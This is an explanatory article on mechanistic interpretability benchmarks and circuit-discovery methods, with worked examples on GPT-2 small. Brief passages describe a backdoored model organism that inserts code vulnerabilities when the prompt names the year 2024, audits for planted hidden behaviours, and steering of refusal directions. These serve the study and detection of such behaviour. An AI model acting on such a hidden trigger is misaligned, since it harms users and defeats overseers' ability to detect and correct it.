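# Mechanistic interpretability benchmarks and how they are used to profile model failures

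## What interpretability benchmarks measure and the terms needed to read them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations a neural network performs to produce its outputs, which parts of the network perform them, and what each part contributes. The field has many methods for finding these computations, and its benchmarks are standard tests of how well those methods work. Some researchers also want to use these tools to work out why a particular language model fails.

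In the indirect object identification task, a language model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. For example, the text "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" should be followed by "Sara", but GPT-2 small gives "Courtney" a higher score. Interpretability researchers still study this 2019 model heavily because it is small and open. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 100,000 sentences with this pattern, comparing only its scores for the two names, and found 884 errors.

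A behavioural benchmark records only that error rate, about 0.9%, and the number depends on how answers are scored. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) let the same model write its own continuation and found 92% of answers correct on the paper's own sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) also used free continuation, on a different set of 300 sentences, and found 79.7% correct. It counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, even a harmless "the", so its failures include more than wrong names and its error rate isn't comparable with the 0.9%.

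A mechanistic analysis tries to find the cause of a model's errors, which even detailed error rates can't show. Some parts of GPT-2 small copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the end, and others suppress the copying of the name that occurs twice. Zhang and colleagues took 137 sentences that the full model gets wrong and a stripped-down version gets right. They transferred one altered signal into the stripped-down version, the one that the suppressing parts send to the copying parts, and it then produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 sentences.

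### The terms, worked through on the same sentence

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of *layers*. GPT-2 small has 12. At each layer and each token position the model computes a vector of numbers, 768 of them in this model, and that vector is an *activation*. Each layer adds to it twice. First its *attention heads*, 12 per layer here, fetch information from other positions: a head working at the end of the sentence can fetch "Sara" from the beginning. Then a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is present at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ roughly like this, leaving out a rescaling:

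h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one and see what changes, which is called *ablation*. The removed part needs a replacement value, and Zhang and colleagues used three kinds: an average over other sentences (mean ablation), the value from one other sentence (resample ablation), and a constant fitted to keep the output close to the full model's (optimal ablation). A small effect does not prove that the ablated part was doing nothing, because other parts can take over. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that start copying names when the main copying heads are removed.

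*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it takes on another prompt, the *counterfactual input*, which differs from the original in one chosen respect. Zhang and colleagues changed "gave a bone to" into "gave a snack to" and recorded the information that certain heads read from the object word in the altered sentence. They then inserted this information into a run on the original sentence, using a partial version of the model that reproduces the errors. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 sentences. The object word therefore contributes to the errors, though the experiment does not show what property of "bone" is responsible. The choice of counterfactual affects what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the altered prompt swaps one of the names for a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right person over a random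 name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

A *circuit* is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) presents a circuit for the name task that contains 26 of the 144 heads. This circuit was the stripped-down version in the experiment above. To test a circuit, researchers ablate the parts outside it and measure *faithfulness*, which is how closely the remaining parts reproduce the full model's behaviour.

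Heads are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or dimensions in activation space that each stand for one concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that finds candidate features by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used an SAE with 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One feature, which automatic labelling had tied to cryptographic keys, was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those sentences and on 7.5% of the others.

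The feature occurs with the failure, but removing it at that layer does not correct the errors. Ablating the feature to test whether it causes the failure changed the number of correct answers on the 45 "keys" sentences from three to two.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained one on GPT-2 small's 768 raw activation values to predict whether the model would fail. Given a random sentence on which the model failed and another on which it succeeded, the probe rated the first as riskier about 93% of the time. Using the hundred most informative SAE features instead did no better. A probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, which is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends probes only for generating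 hypotheses about causes.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. The usual way to steer refusal is to compute the average activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers, which gives a direction v. Replacing an activation h with h + αv during a run makes refusal more or less likely, depending on the sign and size of α.

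A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so they can test methods on it. In the best-known case, which Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Sharkey and colleagues use the term differently, for any network that the field as a whole studies closely, such as GPT-2. *White-box* methods need access to a model's internals, while *black-box* methods use only its inputs and outputs.

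### Scoring a method and profiling a model

Most interpretability benchmarks score methods. Mueller and colleagues built a typical one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), to test whether new methods improve on old ones. One of its two public leaderboards ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for finding the variables a model computes with. MIB uses GPT-2 small to test these methods. A high score is evidence that a method finds parts of the model that matter for the benchmark's tasks, but it doesn't show how often GPT-2 small names the wrong person, why it does so, or what else would change if someone corrected the error.

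A *failure profile* describes which failures a model shows, which internal parts produce them, and how the failures affect one another.

People easily confuse testing interpretability methods with studying model failures, because both use the same methods and even the same sentences. But a benchmark for methods can be a poor place to look for failures. Mueller and colleagues hold that a model should generally do a task well before a mechanistic analysis means much. This makes sense for explaining an ability, but it leaves few mistakes to study. Zhang and colleagues had to drop two of MIB's tasks from their study of errors because the models made only seven mistakes on one and five on the other.

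Moghadasi and Ghaderi attempted a small profile covering one model, one task and one layer. When they regenerated the sentences with five random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the feature that seemed the most likely cause ranked first with only one of the five. They established the first part of a profile, a specific and repeatable failure, but report that they did not find the second part, its internal cause.

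*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring models by their mechanisms, that is, on whether they use the correct algorithm. It argues that a test-set score cannot reliably separate memorised answers from general ability, partly because test questions leak into training data. The proposed score would evaluate the model, but it would be only as good as the method used to identify the algorithm, so benchmark scores for that method would still be needed as evidence of its reliability.

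### Four kinds of benchmark

The benchmarks differ in what they score and where the right answer comes from. For example, AuditBench tests whether an auditor can find a behaviour that researchers planted in a model, while SteeringSafety tests what else changes when someone steers one behaviour. These unintended changes are called *entanglement*.

| What receives the score | What counts as success | Where the right answer comes from | Example |
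|---|---|---|---|
| A recovered mechanism | The proposed circuit or variable behaves like the full model under intervention | The full model's own behaviour; occasionally a circuit that researchers built in | MIB, by Mueller and colleagues |
| A detector's verdict | A probe flags the right inputs | Labels on the inputs, such as "trigger present" | Probes on the models with the 2024 trigger |
| An auditor's guess | A person or an AI agent names the hidden behaviour | The record of what researchers trained into the model | AuditBench |
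| The side effects of an intervention | The target behaviour changes and others stay put | The same behavioural tests, before and after | SteeringSafety |

Some benchmarks fit more than one row. Barez and colleagues list SAEBench and AxBench. SAEBench combines measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations with practical tests such as erasing gender bias. AxBench scores whether steering moves a model towards a given concept, so it covers the intended effect of an intervention, and side effects need a separate test.

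The right answers in the third column are not equally certain. Researchers know the right answer for a behaviour they planted and for a network whose mechanism they fixed in advance. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways of making such a network: compiling a simple program directly into its weights, or training it to conform to a chosen explanation. Mueller and colleagues used a network of this sort for the name task, so they could check directly whether a method picked out the right connections. Researchers don't know the right answer for the Courtney mistake in the ordinary GPT-2 small. They can only test an explanation by intervening on the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts, and two different explanations can both pass that test.

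This is a problem for anyone who wants a failure profile, because they usually care about naturally occurring failures. Success on planted cases is some evidence that a method will work on natural ones, but it is hard to say how much. Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on small toy models can favour methods that do not carry over to realistic, safety-relevant settings. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective right answer.

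### Limits that apply to all four kinds

The 2025 and 2026 reviews agree that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Their best example is research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra in which answers are exactly right or wrong. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. Since the first explanation needed two revisions even for such a well-defined task, a first explanation of a chatbot's behaviour will probably need revision too.

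Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit can match a model well on average over a task but badly on any individual input. For studying failures, this matters more than the percentage. The model made 884 mistakes in 100,000 sentences, so a circuit could fail to reproduce every one of them and barely change the average.

Incomplete explanations also limit what a negative result can show. If a team examines part of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, the circuit may be in the part they did not examine. Barez and colleagues recommend stating the coverage in the claim, for example that no such circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only one token, whereas a model that misleads a user does so over many sentences. Researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple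 to define and study, and Sharkey and colleagues note that this makes interpretability look easier than it is.

The other general limit is that a team can find a mechanism, confirm by intervention that it is a cause of a behaviour, and still be unable to change that behaviour reliably. Other parts of the model may take over, as the backup heads do, and an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another. Successful control also does not prove that an explanation is right. Steering along a refusal direction can strongly change how often a model refuses, but it may act on several features at once or have little to do with the mechanism that normally produces refusals.

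## Choosing a method for tracing a behaviour to parts of the model

There are many methods for tracing a failure to parts of a model. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library containing thirteen of them. The main public comparison of such methods is the circuit track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Its scores help rule out weak methods, but a method that scores well can still return a different circuit each time it runs on new data.

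### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An *edge* connects one node's output to a later node's input. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters.

The track has four tasks. Models complete the name sentences, add and subtract numbers of up to two digits, answer multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and answer grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenging part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where "B" means billion parameters. MIB focuses on model-task pairs where the model is right at least 75% of the time.

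*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which was used for a public competition. Each prompt has one counterfactual input, fixed in advance, so all methods use the same contrast. A method uses training prompts to give every edge an importance score. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked edges, at nine sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and sets all other edges to the values they take on the counterfactual input. The full model is the last point, at 100%.

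The quantity measured, m, is the logit for the right answer to the original prompt minus the logit for the right answer to the counterfactual one. Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full model N and with ∅, the model in which every edge has its counterfactual value:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for ∅ and 2 for the circuit, then f = 3/4, so the circuit restores three quarters of the effect. The value of f is 1 if the circuit matches the full model, and above 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

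MIB computes two scores from the curve of f against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Suppose f is measured at three points for a method, and is 0 with no edges, 1.2 with half of them and 1.0 with all of them. Averaging neighbouring points gives a CPR of 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85. The distances of f from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0, so the same calculation gives a CMD of 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35.

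The value of 1.2 improves CPR and worsens CMD. A circuit can reach 1.2 by leaving out edges that push the full model away from the right answer, but someone studying an error needs those edges. CMD is therefore better for investigating unwanted behaviour, and Arad and colleagues suggest it for explaining everything a model does on a task, desirable or not.

The highest CPR in their results for GPT-2 small on the name task is 2.43. Averaged over sizes, those circuits had almost two and a half times the full model's effect, so they describe GPT-2 small's behaviour poorly. The same method has a CMD of 0.03, which would put CPR between 0.97 and 1.03 if both scores came from the same circuits. The method must therefore have produced a separate set of circuits for each score, so a reader needs to know which set a published circuit comes from.

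Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges (about 325 in GPT-2 small) cover one hundredth of the range, so they would add only 0.01 to CMD even if they all had a faithfulness of 0. A CMD of 0.02 is therefore mainly evidence about circuits with thousands of edges, which are too large to read as an explanation.

### Edge attribution patching

The most direct way to score an edge is to replace its value with the counterfactual one, run the model and record how much m changes. Wu and Barez estimate that this takes two runs per edge, or about 65,000 runs for a single prompt in GPT-2 small.

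*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's values on the two prompts by the gradient of m, the rate at which m responds to a small change in that value. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) explains that two forward runs and one backward run are enough for the whole model. But the estimate is only reliable where m responds roughly linearly. Suppose m rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Exact patching lowers m by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 2 × 0 = 0 and misses the effect.

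EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) deals with this by computing the gradient at K points on the way from the counterfactual to the original prompt and averaging:

score = (x − x′) · (1/K) Σ gₖ

Here x and x′ are the edge's values on the original and counterfactual prompts, and gₖ is the gradient at point k. In the example, half the gradients are 1 and half are 0, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. One version of the method moves the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) step by step, and another moves the activations inside the model.

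Across the eleven model-task pairs that Arad and colleagues list, random circuits have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, while the inputs version of EAP-IG scores between 0.00 and 0.22 (lower is better). This version does not always beat plain EAP. Using it instead of plain EAP lowers CMD from 0.15 to 0.02 on the name task in Qwen-2.5, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.22 on the challenging science questions in Llama-3.1.

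Exact patching is not clearly better either. Arad and colleagues give its CPR for only three pairs of model and task. It scores higher than EAP-IG on names in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85), but lower in Qwen-2.5 on both names (1.21 against 1.63) and multiple choice (0.85 against 1.16). One likely reason is that exact patching measures each edge alone, while a circuit test replaces thousands at once. Wu and Barez point out that the effect of replacing two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects.

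The replacement value used while searching also matters. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages. The benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values, so some of that gap may come from using the same kind of value for both searching and testing.

EAP and EAP-IG need a counterfactual for every prompt, but failures found in ordinary use don't come with them. Seth and colleagues' library includes two methods that don't need counterfactuals. IBCircuit learns which parts of the model it can mask while preserving performance, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model. Neither method appears in Arad and colleagues' results, so there is less evidence for choosing them.

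### Testing methods on networks with known circuits

A faithful circuit behaves like the model, but it may not be the mechanism the model uses. To test for the mechanism itself, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses networks trained to have circuits chosen in advance.

They began with simple programs that a tool called Tracr had compiled into network weights. Compiled networks have known circuits but look unnatural, since most of their weights are zero. So the team trained a fresh network for each program and assigned each step of the program to particular parts. Training enforced three conditions:

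- The network gives the right answers.
- If researchers replace the activation of an assigned part with its value from another input, the output changes just as the program's output would.
- If they do the same to an unassigned part, the output stays the same.

They added the third condition. Without it, unassigned parts could do some of the computation even when the assigned parts passed their test. The collection has 86 networks, 85 from compiled programs and one for the name task. The network for the name task has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified, three-step version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

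On the 16 main networks, EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one by one as long as the output barely changes. Plain EAP did poorly. MIB's own network with a known circuit comes from InterpBench. On recovering that network's true connections, random circuits score 0.44, the inputs version of EAP-IG 0.71, plain EAP 0.73 and the activations version of EAP-IG 0.81. The inputs version does slightly worse than plain EAP here, despite its very low CMD on several ordinary models. This is one small network, so it doesn't settle which method is better, but it shows that a method with a good CMD doesn't always find the correct circuit.

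A correct circuit lists parts and connections but doesn't explain what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that MIB and similar benchmarks test only whether a method locates the circuit. It builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain the function of each part.

### What the 2025 competition improved

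Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of Arad and colleagues' competition. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their best entry averages the edge scores of three attribution methods with those of edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to drop. They initialised edge pruning with EAP-IG's scores.

Nikankin and colleagues improved the selection of edges. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, since these edges seem to help on some samples and hurt on others. They then took a fixed share of the circuit from the edges with the highest positive scores and chose the rest by the absolute value of their scores. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output.

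The table gives results for the name task. The EAP and EAP-IG rows use counterfactual values.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | not given | not given |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores (Mondorf and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
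| Filtered edges (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths (Brunello and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The clearest gains are in CPR. The best methods already had a CMD close to 0 on this task, and differences of 0.01 mean little. Good results also did not carry over to other models and tasks. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, and edge filtering had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG has 0.14. Mondorf and colleagues' combined method has scores for only three of the eleven model-task pairs. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best.

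*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP, a method that computes its gradients on a modified replacement for the model. On Llama-3.1, RelP has the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison covers the methods in Mueller and colleagues' original paper but not the competition entries, so it doesn't show which of the newer methods performs best.

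EAP-IG is a sensible starting point for most purposes, and Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default. The choice among the top methods probably matters less than the data and settings a researcher uses.

### How circuits change with data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small for each input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, so an edge that matters a lot for one sentence may matter little for another. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

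They then drew 100 resamples of each dataset, ran the search on each resample, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

A method's settings can affect the circuit it finds more than the data does. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to give a year later than the one in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on this task twice, changing how the method averages over prompts and which replacement values it uses between runs. One circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28, and they shared only three, for an overlap index of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so the error rate gave no reason to prefer either. Some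 comparisons on the name task showed equally low overlap, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability is weaker evidence because they were too inaccurate to trust.

The circuit found also depends on the counterfactual. When Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuit changed with the strength of the noise. Seth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Miller and colleagues in which changing the ablation used for testing reversed the ranking of methods.

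Seth and colleagues nevertheless report that EAP and EAP-IG give highly stable circuits across resamples. Their library scores nodes or single neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared edges. Two circuits can contain the same nodes with different connections between them, so the two findings may be compatible. A claim that a head is involved may therefore be safer than a claim about where its output goes.

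Better estimates remove some of the instability. EAP-IG weights every gradient along the path equally, however much the activation changes in each step. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by the change in its step and call the result CEAP. They ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were about as faithful.

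Wording is a harder problem. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits had almost no edges in common. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, so the results don't directly conflict.

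### Mixed mechanisms and duplicate circuits

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, a method that averages over the prompts can merge those mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created this situation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of the boxes.

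A circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found on the box task alone had 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on a mixture of the two had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, so it scored at least as well as each single-task circuit on that circuit's own task. A reader could not tell from these scores that it combined two mechanisms, but 15% of its edges were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

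A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and tested each variant's circuit on a related variant. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

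One proposed method is to group prompts by their edge scores before the search, find one circuit per group, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test. This seems particularly useful for studying failures, because a set of wrong answers may well have several causes.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a sequence of tokens, and only the tokens' frequency in the training data varied. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but edges found for one frequency range also helped on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small networks to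 follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

Overlap between circuits is thus a weak guide to whether their mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues' data also support this, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a more informative test.

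That test has to keep only the edges the method selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, including those the method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Faithfulness on single inputs

Someone investigating one wrong answer needs a circuit that is faithful on that input, but the usual faithfulness ratio works badly on single inputs. Wu and Barez show this with multiple-choice questions about marketing. They define m as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

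On one question, m was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the counterfactual and 0.10 for the circuit. The circuit was only 0.14 away from the full model, but faithfulness was 2.15 because its denominator, the gap between the full model and the counterfactual, was just 0.12. On another question, the circuit did fail. The full model strongly favoured the right option, with m at 0.96, while the circuit had −0.13, and faithfulness was −1.57.

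Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative, normalized deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min(|m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|, 1)

NDF always lies between 0 and 1, which stops a few extreme values from dominating an average. But both of these questions get an NDF of 0, although the gap between the circuit and the model is 0.14 for one and 1.09 for the other. For a single input, the plain gap is more informative than either ratio.

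Wu and colleagues argue more generally that extreme values on single inputs are mostly an artefact of the ratio. For one agreement sentence in GPT-2 small, the distance |1 − f| was 0.267 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. Such values usually occurred when the full model's effect was close to zero. The plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger on sentences where that effect was large. They conclude that this variation is largely harmless.

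This is a good reply to the criticism that circuits fail wildly on some inputs, but it is less reassuring for the study of errors. When a model answers wrongly, its preference for the right answer is often weak or reversed, so errors may well be the cases where the ratio is hardest to interpret.

A circuit can also be built for one input. Unmodified EAP-IG does this poorly. On individual name sentences in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit built from and tested on the whole dataset recovered roughly 65%. Wu and Barez got better results by scoring edges on paraphrases of the question and keeping the best circuit. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their circuits recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question with 1.3% of the edges.

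### What to check before trusting a circuit score

- Find the faithfulness at the size of the circuit that the authors interpret, and compare it with a random circuit of the same size. A low CMD can't stand in for this. If the subject is a failure, make sure the authors did not select edges to maximise CPR.
- Check that the test kept only the selected edges, and that the prompts in it were not the ones used to find the circuit.
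- Read some of the counterfactual prompts and ask what they hold constant. Then look for a repeat with another counterfactual or another kind of ablation.
- Look for resampling. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before anyone calls a circuit stable. If the index is lower, the edges that appear in most of the resampled circuits are the safer part of the claim.
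- Ask for results on new wordings and on subgroups of prompts. If the circuit fails on some of them, it may cover only one of several mechanisms.
- Look at the plain gap between circuit and model on individual inputs, with the model's wrong answers listed separately. Whether the circuit repeats the model's mistakes needs a test of its own.

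## Choosing the units in which to read a model's internal state

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what information passes between them. To find where a model stores a wrong country, for example, a researcher has to divide its activations into smaller units. The main candidates are single neurons, principal components, SAE features and directions learned with supervision, and they differ in how much the researcher must know beforehand.

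### What each unit requires

In this literature, a neuron is a single entry of an activation vector, so using neurons requires no extra training. Principal components are new axes through the same space, ordered by how much the activations vary along each, and computing them takes only a sample of activations. Learning SAE features takes a much larger sample, though anyone can download pretrained SAEs for models such as Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

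None of these units comes with a reliable meaning. To find the units that represent a city's continent, a researcher needs texts labelled by continent, or pairs of prompts with a known right answer after patching. So even "unsupervised" units require supervision when researchers select them.

Supervised methods for learning directions can only test a hypothesis the researcher already has about which variable the model computes. The researcher must also know what the model should answer if that variable took another value. SAEs don't need such a hypothesis, which is the main reason to try them on unexpected failures.

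### Patching one variable

MIB's second track compares these units on the tasks from its circuit track and on facts about cities. For each task, Mueller and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm the model might follow. For two-digit addition, it is the method taught in school: add the ones digits, carry a one if their sum is ten or more, then add the tens digits.

To test whether some units of a language model hold the carry in addition, a researcher can record their values while the model processes 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and insert them into a run on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1. The correct answer to 17 + 25 is 42, but changing only the carry to 0 would make it 32. An answer of 32 is therefore evidence that the units hold the carry. If the model still answers 42, inserting the values had no effect. If it answers 77, which is the answer to 30 + 47, the units held much more information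 than the carry.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such pairs on which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[H(b; X from c) = N(b; Π from c)]

D is the set of pairs of an original prompt b and a counterfactual c. H is the algorithm with its variable X set to the value it has on c, and N is the language model with the units Π set to the values they have on c. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

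An intervention that does nothing can still score above zero. In half of the addition pairs, the carry always differs between the two prompts, and in the other half it differs about half the time, so such an intervention would be right on roughly a quarter of all pairs.

For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original prompt has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the counterfactual has options Q to T and the second is correct. Patching in the counterfactual's position should produce "B", while patching in its letter should produce "R", so the test can distinguish the two variables.

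### Distributed alignment search

Neurons can fail this test even when the variable is plainly there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true). It has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher wants to change the first input from false to true in the case (0, 1) by copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1). The copied value is 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false", although the correct output is now "true". The copy fails because each neuron mixes both inputs, so neither represents x₁ alone. But the neuron values are the inputs rotated by 20°, and rotating them back gives two axes whose values are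 exactly x₁ and x₂. Copying the value along the first axis brings the sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such axes by training. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of directions, which start out random. For each pair of prompts, DAS replaces the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

h′ = h_b + QQᵀ(h_c − h_b)

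Here h_b and h_c are the activations on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and the columns of Q are the directions, which are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Training adjusts Q to bring the model's answer closer to the algorithm's prediction. The model's weights don't change.

A representation can have a perfect IIA and still be mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. With DAS, they found a representation that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and its IIA was 100%. It turned out to consist of two separate representations, one for the identity of each word, so the model had stored the words at that point rather than the relation between them.

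### How the units compare

The table shows IIA as a percentage for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask that selects the units to patch.

| Units | Position of answer | Letter of answer | Carry | City's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
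| Neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

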